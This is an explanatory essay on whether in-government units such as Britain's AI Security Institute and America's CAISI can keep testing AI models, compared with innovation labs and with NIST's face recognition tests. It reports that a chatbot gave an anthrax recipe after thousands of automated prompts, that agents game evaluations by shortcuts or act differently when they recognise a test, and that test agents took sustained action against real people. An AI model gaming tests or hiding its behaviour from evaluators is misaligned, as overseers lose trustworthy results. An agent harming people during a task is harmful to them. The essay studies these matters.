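# Can in-government innovation labs build lasting capacity to evaluate AI systems?

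## Innovation labs and government AI testing units

A government innovation lab is a small unit inside a public administration that tries new methods of making policy or designing services, outside normal departmental routines. Governments have opened such labs since at least the late 1990s, and many closed when a minister or mayor was replaced or priorities changed. Since 2023, several governments have also set up AI testing units, which measure what AI models can do, how they fail and how well their safeguards hold. These units look much like the labs. If they share the labs' weaknesses, a government could lose its ability to judge AI models within a few years of acquiring it.

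### What labs do and whom they answer to

A typical lab project starts from a service that works badly. Staff interview the people who use it, sketch an alternative, try it on a small group and pass the result to the department in charge. The Bangladesh government's lab, for instance, aimed to cut the time, cost and number of visits a citizen needed to get a public service, according to *Innovation labs through the looking glass*, a review by the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI). Wellstead, Gofen and Carter (2021) estimated in *Policy innovation lab scholarship* that well over 450 lab-like bodies exist worldwide, most founded since 2011. That count includes universities and charities. OPSI's directory of public labs lists 137 cases from 37 countries and four international organisations.

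Most innovation labs are small. *Discovering Innovation Labs in the Public Sector* (Tonurist, Kattel and Lember, 2015) studied 11 labs in Europe, North America and Australia. Their teams had two to 17 people, six or seven on average, and none had an annual budget above €1.5 million. *The limits of policy labs* (Lewis, 2020) drew on a survey of 52 labs in Australia and New Zealand, some of them outside government. About half had five staff or fewer, though the largest had more than 80.

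A lab usually answers formally to a ministry or city department, which has a say over its budget. But most of the labs that Tonurist and colleagues studied set their own goals, and the lab heads attributed this freedom to the support of a minister, mayor or senior official. Such a sponsor's backing keeps the lab funded and heard. Lewis concluded that labs survive only as long as they have political patronage, citing the closures of the Helsinki Design Lab and Denmark's MindLab. OECD OPSI advises labs not to rely on a single sponsor.

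### The British and American units

Britain's testing unit grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It started in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce (Infosecurity Magazine, 2023) and was later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. On 2 November 2023, at the end of a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The institute took on safety research and testing, while the search for new uses of AI in public services stayed with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to Markson's *Government AI taskforce to become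 an institute* (2023).

The UK government said in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the change put the taskforce "on a permanent footing". That permanence rested on a ministerial decision. The founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), is a command paper, which a minister presents to Parliament. Command papers do not make law, so it could not give AISI a statutory footing, meaning an existence, duties or powers set out in legislation.

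On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute, and the UK government announced a new team on criminal misuse of AI, in partnership with the Home Office. The institute's remit still extended beyond hackers and terrorists, and in a letter about the change Kyle also warned of risks that come from the models themselves. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

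The American unit has remained in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, but its name and purpose have changed. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In June of that year, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick charged it with writing guidelines on the security of AI systems and helping industry develop voluntary standards. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports that President Trump issued an order in September 2026 replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" in official usage. After the order, the unit became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

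The American centre's mandate combines AI testing with trade policy. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre runs unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, assesses models from "adversary" countries, and represents American interests against "burdensome" regulation by foreign governments. AISI has no comparable mandate to defend its country's AI industry abroad.

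Both units belong to an international network of testing bodies from ten governments: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The members compare methods. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the list of agreed practices and open questions on automated testing that they issued after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. China and India have similar institutes, according to The New York Times, but are not on NIST's list of members. Britain has used its lead in testing for diplomacy. In Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Liz Kendall, then technology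 secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI.

### How a unit tests a model

Suppose a company is about to release a frontier model, and AISI wants to know whether the model would help a criminal break into a corporate network.

AISI can do pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model before its release, only if the developer agrees to give it access, and the developer may withdraw that access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to compel a company to share anything. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to hold back new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access only after 17 days. CAISI also works through voluntary agreements. Neither unit needs permission to test an open-weight model, whose files anyone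 can download. CAISI could assess GLM-5.2 because the Chinese company Z.ai had released it as an open-weight model in June 2026.

The unit then chooses a risk to look for. AISI's research includes cyber misuse, the strength of safeguards, loss of human control and the influence of chatbots on people's views. CAISI has narrower instructions to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks. In both countries, staff choose within limits that politicians set and can change, as they have done twice with the American mandate.

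Next the testers turn the risk into tasks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has used a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, according to The New York Times. For biological weapons, testers may try to talk a chatbot into giving instructions it should refuse. Designing these tasks depends mainly on the unit's own staff, who have to understand both the models and the weapons. It also depends on how much the developer tells them, and accounts of this conflict. AISI describes "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, while The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created. Access may vary by company, or the institute may see safety methods but not training details.

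To measure hacking ability, the testers run the model as an agent, with software that lets it issue commands, read the results and continue without a person at each step. They give it tools and a compute budget, which caps how much processing it may use. A model that fails on a small budget may succeed on a larger one. The results of safeguard tests also depend on how much effort the testers make. One chatbot refused when AISI's red team, the staff who play the attacker, asked it directly how to make anthrax, but it supplied a recipe after they sent it thousands of automated prompts. AISI draws on the state for computing power, with priority access to public machines worth more than £1.5 billion.

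Running agents with real tools is also dangerous. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber test. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then resumed most testing around the start of October with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of runs (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's intelligence service GCHQ, helped fix the test environment.

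Scoring is simple when a task has a definite end. In a 32-step task, for example, the agent either completes every step or stops at an earlier one, and repeated runs show how often it finishes. A recipe for a pathogen is harder to score because an expert must judge whether it would work. Scores are also less certain than they look, because an agent may reach the right answer by a shortcut the testers did not intend, or a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. CAISI has published research on the first problem, "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations", and AISI studies the second as a separate question.

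The results then go to the developer. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and report back. AISI cannot order a fix or delay a release, and it says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. Results also go to ministers and security agencies, and AISI's leaders can have direct contact with the prime minister. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advised Keir Starmer on AI when he was prime minister. On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day.

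Last, someone decides which findings the public may read. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it judged too dangerous for general release, and AISI published its findings on the model six days later. AISI shares much of its other work only with certain agencies and companies. Some of that secrecy is sensible, since publishing a working method for extracting an anthrax recipe would be dangerous. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether AISI withheld a finding because it was dangerous or because it was awkward for a company or a minister.

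### Four tests of lasting capacity

A testing unit has lasting capacity if it can keep testing well through changes of government, its findings are independent, its staff are skilled, and its work has some effect on decisions. A unit can meet some of these four criteria without meeting the others.

Survival means that the testing continues, even if the unit's name changes. AISI is still operating after the government that founded it left office. If a unit closes but a permanent department takes over its staff, methods or tasks, the unit has been absorbed, which counts as partial survival. In the opposite case, a unit keeps its offices but ministers give it a different job.

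To be independent, a testing unit must be able to report findings that its sponsor or the companies that supply its models would prefer not to hear. A unit that loses access to models when it embarrasses a developer is not independent, even if its minister never interferes.

The staff test is whether government can hire people who can evaluate AI systems, and replace them when they leave. Many at AISI gave up far higher pay at AI companies for what some call a "tour of duty". These tours are temporary, as are term appointments, which are government jobs with a fixed end date.

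Influence is the hardest to establish. It requires evidence that a finding led a developer to change a model or a government to change a decision. If a company fixes a flaw after AISI reports it, that is fair evidence that AISI influences safeguards, but little evidence of whether any finding would stop a release.

### How far the comparison with labs goes

AI testing units closely resemble innovation labs in several respects. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says that it was designed "like a startup in the government", and Tonurist and colleagues heard much the same from lab heads, who valued a lean structure that let them work "quick and dirty". The testing units are also young. AISI turned three in November 2026, and some of the lab heads put the average life of a lab at three to four years, though that figure came from their own inquiries and not from the study's data. The testing units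 have also needed sponsors, the most important being Sunak.

AISI resembles the innovation labs less closely in size. It has more than 100 technical staff, which makes it larger than any lab in Lewis's survey but still small compared with a government department. Size may not matter much, since Lewis found no clear relationship between how large a lab was and how long it lasted.

Staffing is a weak point in the comparison between innovation labs and AI testing units. The government-based labs in Lewis's survey recruited heavily from within the public sector, although some labs do bring in designers and anthropologists. AISI's senior scientists came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and many of its staff could return to industry for several times the salary. A testing unit with secure funding may therefore be at greater risk of losing its staff than the labs' experience suggests.

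Testing units have other advantages over innovation labs. They work with intelligence and defence agencies on threats that few ministers would want to be seen ignoring, which gives them political protection that a lab redesigning forms lacks. Their output is also easier to measure. A testing unit can point to a safeguard that it broke in six hours and that the developer then repaired. Labs rarely face strict evaluation, and Lewis found little evidence that their design methods spread across whole governments.

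The evidence on labs is limited. Tonurist and colleagues found 35 labs but could study only eleven. Wellstead and colleagues reviewed 70 publications and found that the studies described labs without rigorously testing what caused their successes or failures. The record is good evidence that losing a sponsor is dangerous for a lab, but we can't infer from it how dangerous, or whether a security role would have saved the labs that closed.

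AI testing units depend on a few companies in a way that innovation labs do not. When Tonurist and colleagues asked lab heads who shaped their strategy, they ranked industrial partners and corporations among the least influential. A lab that wants to study a benefits office needs only the cooperation of another part of government, whereas a testing unit needs access to models owned by a handful of mostly American companies. During those 17 days in the autumn of 2026, AISI still had its budget, staff and place in the Cabinet Office, but it could not count on seeing the next model before release.

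## The case that such units rarely last

Most people who doubt that small expert units can last in government have studied innovation labs, not AI testing. They argue that a lab's problems follow from one another. A minister or mayor creates the lab by a personal decision, which a successor can reverse just as easily. The lab works outside normal budgets and rules, so it has no secure funding. Its benefits take years to appear and are hard to measure, and it irritates departments by pressing them to change how they work. So when the sponsor leaves, few people in government have a reason to defend it.

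Wells (2023), in *The rise and fall of innovation labs in the aid sector*, applied this argument to aid agencies, which opened hundreds of labs and then closed or absorbed many of them. The essay draws on Wells's 2022 case study in *Third World Quarterly* of a lab inside an aid agency, which the agency eventually dissolved. Wells called the lab the "Innovation Space" to keep the agency anonymous.

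According to Wells, the same things that made labs attractive also made them vulnerable. Leaders frustrated by slow procedures liked the idea of a separate unit, but a separate unit easily became isolated and had little effect on the rest of the agency. That made it "an easy cut in the next budget round". Labs also needed a powerful patron because they went against normal procedure. Australia's innovationXchange, for example, did not last long after Julie Bishop, the foreign minister who championed it, left. "Innovation" was also what Wells calls a "magic concept", popular because it was vague. One supporter might want a food-security app and another a partnership with business, so nobody could say whether the lab had succeeded. Wells studied a single anonymous lab, which can't show how common this pattern is, and heard more from the lab's staff than from the rest of the agency.

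### The trade-off between freedom and security

Government rules on hiring, purchasing and auditing protect public money, but they also lead officials to distrust anything unusual, a reaction that OECD's *Innovation labs can't do it all…* compares to an immune response. An auditor may record the financial risk of a new service without counting what the old one wastes. A lab partly shields its staff from these rules and this distrust. But the more separate a lab is, the less other departments depend on it, so they lose less if it closes.

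The main study of this trade-off is Tonurist, Kattel and Lember's *Innovation labs in the public sector* (2017), the journal version of their 2015 paper. The head of each of the 11 labs answered a questionnaire adapted from a European survey of how much freedom public bodies have, then gave a long interview.

The results supported four explanations of why governments create labs: they face more complex problems, need to respond to new technology, copy other governments, and want legitimacy. The last two matter most to the pessimists' case, since a government that opens a lab because labs are fashionable has little reason to keep it once they no longer are.

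The labs had no authority over departments, so they depended on goodwill. Their staff worked through personal contacts and tried to get individual officials to adopt an idea as their own, which one lab head called the "Trojan horse strategy". Only a third of the labs took any part in implementing their ideas. More than 60% relied mainly on money they raised project by project, much of it from other public bodies.

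Three of the 11 labs had closed by the time of the interviews, despite press coverage and wide networks. Tonurist and colleagues concluded that the support of a senior executive had mattered most. When the labs lost that support, their small size, separate premises and independence became disadvantages. One interviewee said, "We weren't entwined with the system."

Tonurist and colleagues describe a paradox in which small labs are easy to close, but large ones risk losing the freedom that made them useful. Lab heads feared that a bigger budget would bring tighter control, and the experience of a lab at the US Office of Personnel Management suggests they were right. As labs like it became larger and more visible, they faced demands for precise performance measures.

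The study's explanations for the closures come only from people who had run the labs. It did not include interviews with the ministers or finance officials who closed them, who might have blamed poor results. With only three closures, the study also can't show whether being small or being separate did more harm.

### Are labs unusually fragile?

Ordinary government bodies often close. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, the political scientist David Lewis (2002) traced 426 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62% had ended by the end of that period. Changes of political control in Congress and the White House were among the main causes. He argued that agencies created by statute are harder to close because closing them takes an act of Congress and they can build support among the legislators who fund them.

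*The Politics of Agency Death* (James et al., 2015) examines British executive agencies, which run public services at arm's length from a ministry, between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted heavy media coverage. Agencies that did badly against their targets were no more likely to close, and replacement agencies performed no better than the ones they replaced. Agencies that depended less on the government's budget had some protection from closure.

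Tonurist and colleagues thought that labs close somewhat more often than ordinary agencies, but their sample included no ordinary agencies for comparison. A safer conclusion is that labs face the same kind of risk of closure as other agencies but lack some of the usual defences against it.

The British findings also weaken one step in the pessimists' argument, because if good performance does not protect an agency, a lab might gain little from measuring its benefits better. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British unit that applied psychology to policy, is a partial counterexample. It began with a fixed end date and survived its first review. Tonurist and colleagues attribute its survival to both its rigorous record of results and renewed political backing, but we can't tell which mattered more.

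### Mistakes that labs make themselves

Some labs contribute to their own closure. The OECD's *The Devious Dozen* draws on a directory of labs, published research and conversations with lab staff to list 12 mistaken beliefs behind lab failures. The table restates them in plainer words.

| Problem | Mistaken beliefs |
|---|---|
| Getting others to adopt the work | A lab can run showcase projects alone; telling officials to change their mindset will work; a team of outsiders can change an organisation it does not know |
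| Showing results | Quick wins are enough; someone else will pick up a finished project; a toolkit will change how people work |
| Political capture | One senior sponsor is enough; a leader's pet projects are a safe focus; a national lab can stay in the capital |
| Communication | Officials will see for themselves what the lab offers them; new projects matter more than progress on old ones; closing a lab means failure |

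The list comes from practical experience, and the OECD did not test whether labs that avoided these mistakes lasted longer. The OECD estimates that an innovation needs ten to twelve years to spread, which is longer than it expects a lab to last. A lab therefore has to plan from the start who will take over its work.

### The argument against building more labs

Jack Strachan's *Stop Building Innovation Labs* argues that the early labs did good work because they had real authority, were close to decision-makers and had permission to experiment, and that governments then let those conditions disappear while continuing to open labs. Strachan has worked in the policy lab of HMRC, Britain's tax authority, and now works at CustomerFirst, a team in the Government Digital Service (GDS) that builds and tests new services.

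The early GDS is Strachan's main example. In 2011 its staff set out to change how the British government built online services. They persuaded officials by building GOV.UK, a working website that officials could see and use, and then gained money and authority. Many later labs shifted from running services to writing about them. Meanwhile, governments still fixed their assumptions early when making large commitments and discovered the errors only after work had begun. Strachan's remedy is to test ideas before a government commits itself, and to give the testers enough authority for their results to affect the decision.

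This explains why a lab can do excellent work and still have little effect, but it is less helpful in explaining whether a lab survives. Strachan admits that the right conditions need political capital, which is "genuinely difficult to sustain", so creating them still requires a sponsor. GDS lasted, but by Strachan's account it became slower and more tied up in governance as it matured. CustomerFirst has yet to show sustained influence over major decisions, and Strachan has an interest in its success.

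The OECD also prioritizes changing the surrounding system, but it would keep the labs. It recommends changing the rules on hiring, purchasing, data sharing and audit while labs demonstrate what new methods can do. It warns that a lab will fail if it has to change a whole government by itself.

### Applying the argument to AI testing

AI testing units exist because of decisions by ministers and officials, but so far new leaders have changed the units' work without closing them. AISI has outlasted two prime ministers, Sunak and Starmer. In October 2026 Burnham's government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The British research on agencies would suggest a different outcome, although AISI is not an executive agency and three years is a short time to judge by.

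Wells found the term "innovation" vague, and "AI safety" was vague too. In 2023 it could mean anything from biased software to human extinction. Both governments dropped "safety" from their units' names in 2025. The new words, "security" and "standards", may appeal to politicians who disliked "safety", but if a unit's purpose is this easy to rename, a government can easily change the unit's work as well.

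An established host institution has not been enough to keep a unit stable. *Building the Lab* (Cherop, 2025), a master's thesis based on interviews with the managers and founders of nine European labs, recommends a politically stable host. CAISI has one in NIST. Yet one director lasted only days in April 2026 and the next resigned within months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By November the centre had no permanent leader.

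Testing units can measure their output more easily than labs can, but their most valuable result may be an attack that never happened, which nobody can count. Outsiders can also judge their work only if they publish it. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and ABC News reported that members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped.

The claim that labs irritate the departments they must persuade fits AI testing poorly, because a testing unit's findings create work mainly for AI companies. Within government, the unit is more likely to face competition for control. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the Trump administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.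 Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. Officials who want to run a unit are unlikely to close it, but they may well change its work.

The weakest part of the pessimists' case is the claim that such units lack defenders. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to put the American centre into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, though this is awkward because the centre tests OpenAI's models. None of this support gave the centre a permanent leader or got it publishing again. AI testing units look less likely to close suddenly than to decline slowly, staying open while politicians replace their leaders, change their task or limit who sees their results.

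### When closing a lab is not a failure

The main reply to the pessimists is that they count too many closures as failures. Some governments intend their labs to be temporary. New Zealand's Service Innovation Lab, for example, was an experiment, and its materials stayed online after it closed in 2020. The OECD argues that once ordinary departments learn to work in new ways, they may no longer need a lab. On this view, the best outcome is for a permanent department to absorb the lab.

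Research on ordinary agencies partly supports this reply. David Lewis notes that when the US government ends an agency, it usually transfers the functions elsewhere. For example, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission but created a board in the Department of Transportation to do its remaining work. But when Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines, it also eliminated the bureau's staff and most of its functions.

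An agency can also easily claim, after a lab closes, that it has absorbed the lab's work. UNHCR's *'Peak Lab'*, an essay from the UN refugee agency, announces the end of its Emergency Lab and says that communicating with the people the agency serves is "everybody's job". That could mean the lab's approach has spread through the agency, but it could equally mean that nobody in particular is responsible, which is the mistake the OECD identifies of assuming that someone will pick up the work. Settling this would require knowing which team took on the task, and with what staff and budget.

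Departments would find AI testing harder to absorb than service design. Officials who have learned to interview benefit claimants can keep doing so after the lab closes. But tests of AI models go out of date as the models improve, so a department that inherited AISI's reports and software would also need the people who design new tests, the computing power to run them and agreements with the developers. The reported plan for CAISI would fall well short of that, since it would move three officials to White House offices whose leaders usually change with the president.

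## The case that government can keep testing in-house

AISI's founders argue that the state has to do some AI testing itself, because the testing depends on secrets that only the state holds and because companies have a reason to test their own products leniently. If they are right, a new minister will need the testing as much as the old one did. NIST is also a good precedent, having tested face recognition software since 2000, under five presidents.

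### What a government brings to testing

In AISI's founding paper, DSIT argued that only governments can evaluate national-security risks, because the work requires "very sensitive knowledge". For example, to judge how dangerous a chatbot's advice on making a nerve agent is, a tester has to know which steps people usually fail at, and governments keep some of that knowledge secret. AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, had the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser on its advisory board. In the United States, President Biden instructed the US AI Safety Institute in October 2024 to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations.

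AISI could make only limited use of this advantage. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), AISI's staff tested models that ran on the companies' own computers, so they agreed not to type classified information into them. They asked about harmless viruses instead of dangerous ones. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, reasoned that a model able to plan advanced experiments on harmless viruses could do the same for dangerous ones. Classified knowledge could still help the staff choose tests and judge the answers. Only the government decides who may see that knowledge, but private experts can hold security clearances too, and the taskforce worked with outside groups from the start.

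Government testers also have no product to sell. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Sunak told The New York Times, adding that the job belongs to democratic institutions. TIME reported that before AISI existed, only the AI companies could run such tests, and they had a commercial incentive to press ahead whatever the results. But governments have economic interests too. British ministers wanted the companies to invest in Britain, which gave ministers a reason not to antagonise the companies' leaders.

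A government would need people who could understand private testers' reports even if those testers were perfectly reliable. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the taskforce and now chairs AISI, found one frontier AI researcher among DSIT's roughly 1,500 civil servants when he arrived in June 2023. A month earlier, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had said that nobody in government could get AI right. A minister deciding whether to restrict a model also needs more than the developer's word for what it can do. Jade Leung of AISI told TIME that the big decisions about AI need a body that represents the public, and that only governments have that legitimacy.

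This last argument is the most durable, because it holds even when a government has no special access to models. But it only shows that governments need experts, who might not have to run tests themselves. A government could buy tests from outside firms and employ a few people to check them. The best reply is probably that people who stop running tests soon lose the ability to judge them, since the methods change quickly.

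Governments also need this expertise when they buy AI systems. In March 2026 GSA, the agency that manages much of the US government's purchasing, announced that CAISI would help it develop ways to test AI systems before federal agencies use them.

### A start-up inside government

Ian Hogarth, who led the Frontier AI Taskforce, thought an ordinary government team would be too slow. He called the taskforce "a start-up inside government" in its first progress report (2023). Ministers had modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce from the COVID-19 pandemic and given it an initial £100 million, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth reported to the technology secretary and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the taskforce's director, Oliver Ilott, came from Sunak's private office. Hogarth argued in the AI Security Institute's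 *Fourth progress report* (2024) that government can keep up with AI only if it can "ship fast and iterate", as software companies do.

Heads of innovation labs said much the same about their own units, but the taskforce was less separate from its department than many labs were. The senior official at DSIT answered for its spending, and the usual Treasury controls and conflict-of-interest rules applied. That made it harder for a later minister to treat the unit as an outsider. But its speed was due in good part to the prime minister's personal backing, a kind of support that labs often lost.

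The arrangement produced results quickly. Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* reported that AISI had evaluated 16 models by November 2024. Its staff used automated questions to gauge a model's abilities quickly, and had experts on particular threats test it for longer. They also ran "human uplift" studies, which resemble clinical trials. People with little expertise attempt a potentially harmful task with AI help, and the researchers measure how much the help improves their results. TIME found that at least three of the 16 were frontier models that AISI had tested before launch. One was Google's Gemini Ultra, in which the testers found no significant new risks.

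The New York Times reported that by May 2026 AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge AISI "highly effective", partly because it has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

AISI also built Inspect, a software platform for running evaluations, and made it free for anyone to use. Several other national institutes and independent testers have adopted it. If a future government closed AISI, they could still use Inspect.

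Three years of good work can't show that a unit will last for decades. For that, the best evidence comes from NIST.

### How NIST tests face recognition

Face recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a set of numbers, called a template. It compares two templates to produce a similarity score, and reports a match if the score is above a threshold that the operator chooses. A false positive is a match between photos of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

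Chuck Romine, who ran NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, described the tests to Congress in his February 2020 testimony, *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*. A developer submits its software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developer has never seen. NIST does not let the software learn from these photographs during the test. It then publishes the results under the developer's name. Any organisation in the world may take part for free.

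NIST treats face recognition software as a "black box", according to *Face Recognition*, a set of slides by the NIST scientist Patrick Grother (2026). It measures the software's answers without examining how the software reaches them, so developers don't have to reveal trade secrets. NIST also keeps the test photographs away from developers, so nobody can tune software to get those particular faces right.

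The programme began in 2000 as the Face Recognition Vendor Test, after an earlier series, FERET, had measured the progress of government-sponsored research. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) explains that NIST split the programme in two in 2023. One half tests whether software can identify people, and the other tests tasks such as estimating a person's age. NIST originally held a round every two to four years, but companies asked for more frequent tests as the technology improved, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). Since 2017 developers have been able to submit software at any time, and NIST now accepts a new version from each developer every four months on its main tests.

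The programme has grown since 2013, when sixteen organisations took part. According to Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT*, NIST received 814 one-to-one matching algorithms from 296 developers between 2017 and September 2022. One-to-one matching checks whether two photos show the same person, as at a passport gate. From 2018 to September 2022, NIST also received 369 algorithms for one-to-many matching, which searches a database for a face. Neurotechnology, a participating company, later counted 451 developers in the one-to-one table.

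### What the face tests found

The tests showed that accuracy improved greatly between 2013 and 2018, as developers switched to deep neural networks. By 2018 the best algorithms failed in about 0.25% of searches of FBI mugshots.

A year later NIST published a less flattering study, which tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from the files of the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. In one-to-one matching, NIST found more false positives for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, often by a factor of 10 to 100, depending on the algorithm. Differences in false negatives were much smaller. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such large gap between Asian and white faces. NIST suggested that the training photographs might explain this, but did not test the idea.

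NIST found higher rates of false positives for African American women in one-to-many searches. Such an error can put an innocent person on a list of suspects. But not every algorithm had the problem, and the fairest were also among the most accurate.

NIST then made these comparisons a regular part of its work. Its *FRTE Demographics* lists each one-to-one algorithm's error rates by region of birth, age group and sex, and the ratio of the worst rate to the best. Large differences remain. Among men aged 20 to 35, one algorithm in Grother's slides wrongly matched about one in 24,000 pairs born in Poland but about one in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana, with the same threshold for everyone.

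The programme does well on independence, one of the four criteria for lasting capacity. NIST publicly reported that most of the algorithms in a growing industry worked less well for some groups, and it named the developers. The results also have some influence, since federal agencies rely on them when evaluating systems, according to Biometric Update's *NIST nominee pressed on AI standards, facial recognition oversight*.

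But NIST does not certify software or control how anyone uses it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition errors.

### Text retrieval and the new AI platform

NIST has also tested search software since 1992, through its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Each participating team receives the same collection of documents and the same questions, and returns a ranked list of documents for each question. Because the collections are too large to read in full, NIST pools the documents that the teams ranked highest, and human assessors judge which are relevant. Those judgements become the answer key for scoring every team.

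NIST protects the TREC test by writing new questions, and the answer key does not exist until the teams have submitted their results. It cannot hide the data the way it does in its face recognition tests, because TREC teams run their own software on documents they can read. NIST has also added and dropped tasks as search technology changed. TREC shows that a government body can keep renewing a test for more than 30 years.

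In July 2026 NIST announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform that applies the method of the face tests to AI models more broadly. The laboratory that runs the face tests also manages AITE. An outside organisation, such as a research group, supplies a dataset that nobody else can see and a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST scores them all the same way. In the first three tasks, models analyse images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. The outside organisation learns which model does its task best, and developers learn how they compare with their rivals.

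NIST's road map (2026) includes hundreds of tests and a public leaderboard that shows how uncertain each score is. NIST also wants the platform to be secure enough for sensitive government data, though not for classified data. The platform is still tiny. It launched with three tests and results from one model, and how fast it grows depends on how many organisations take part.

### Why the face tests have lasted

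The face recognition programme is part of NIST, an agency that nobody expects to close. Congress created NIST in 1901, and its staff have worked on biometrics, the measurement of physical traits such as fingerprints and faces, since the 1960s. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security supply photographs for the programme and use NIST's advice, so they would lose something if the tests stopped. Most innovation labs had no such users to defend them.

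The work is also routine. The software has improved greatly since 2000, but NIST still counts the same two kinds of error. When the tests become too easy, it can use harder photographs, such as faces turned sideways or pictures of twins. In August 2025 it paused its face and iris tests for several weeks to install new computers and datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025). A programme with established procedures can more easily continue after its designers leave.

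Finally, NIST never has to persuade developers to hand over their software, because a good result helps them win customers. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertised that it had come first in every category of mugshot search, including one against a gallery of 12 million people, and had earned a top-tier result for fairness in false positives. Vendors now use that fairness measure as a selling point, though it embarrassed much of the industry in 2019.

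These conditions have all been present together, so it is hard to say which matters most. CAISI's troubles show that a permanent parent agency is not enough. Politics could also affect the face recognition programme. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, Senator Ed Markey asked Arvind Raman, the nominee to lead NIST, whether he would keep its results fully public, and Raman would not answer yes or no.

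### What frontier testing lacks

The face tests depend on developers handing over their software, which frontier developers have refused to do. In 2023 the British government asked them for their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run a copy. TIME reported that the companies would not risk their most valuable property. Officials dropped the request after concluding that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface.

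As a result, AISI has to send its questions to the companies' computers. Some researchers worried that a company could watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them. The companies agreed not to keep logs, but AISI has to trust that promise, whereas NIST can keep its photographs private. Open-weight models avoid this problem because testers can run them on their own machines.

Tests of frontier models also go out of date faster. Models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025, according to AISI figures summarised in Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*. Once models pass nearly all the tasks in a set, the set can't show which model is more dangerous, and staff have to write a harder one. They can't always keep the same measure, either, because a test of hacking skill has little in common with a test of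 whether a chatbot can change someone's political opinions. Even for ordinary uses of AI, methods vary widely between applications, as NIST acknowledged in the draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

NIST can publish every face recognition score because nobody can do much harm with an error rate, but AISI has to keep some of its findings secret. AISI also refuses to declare any model safe. Irving told TIME that the science was not strong enough to rule out every risk, and that some experiments needed for more confidence could only happen inside the companies.

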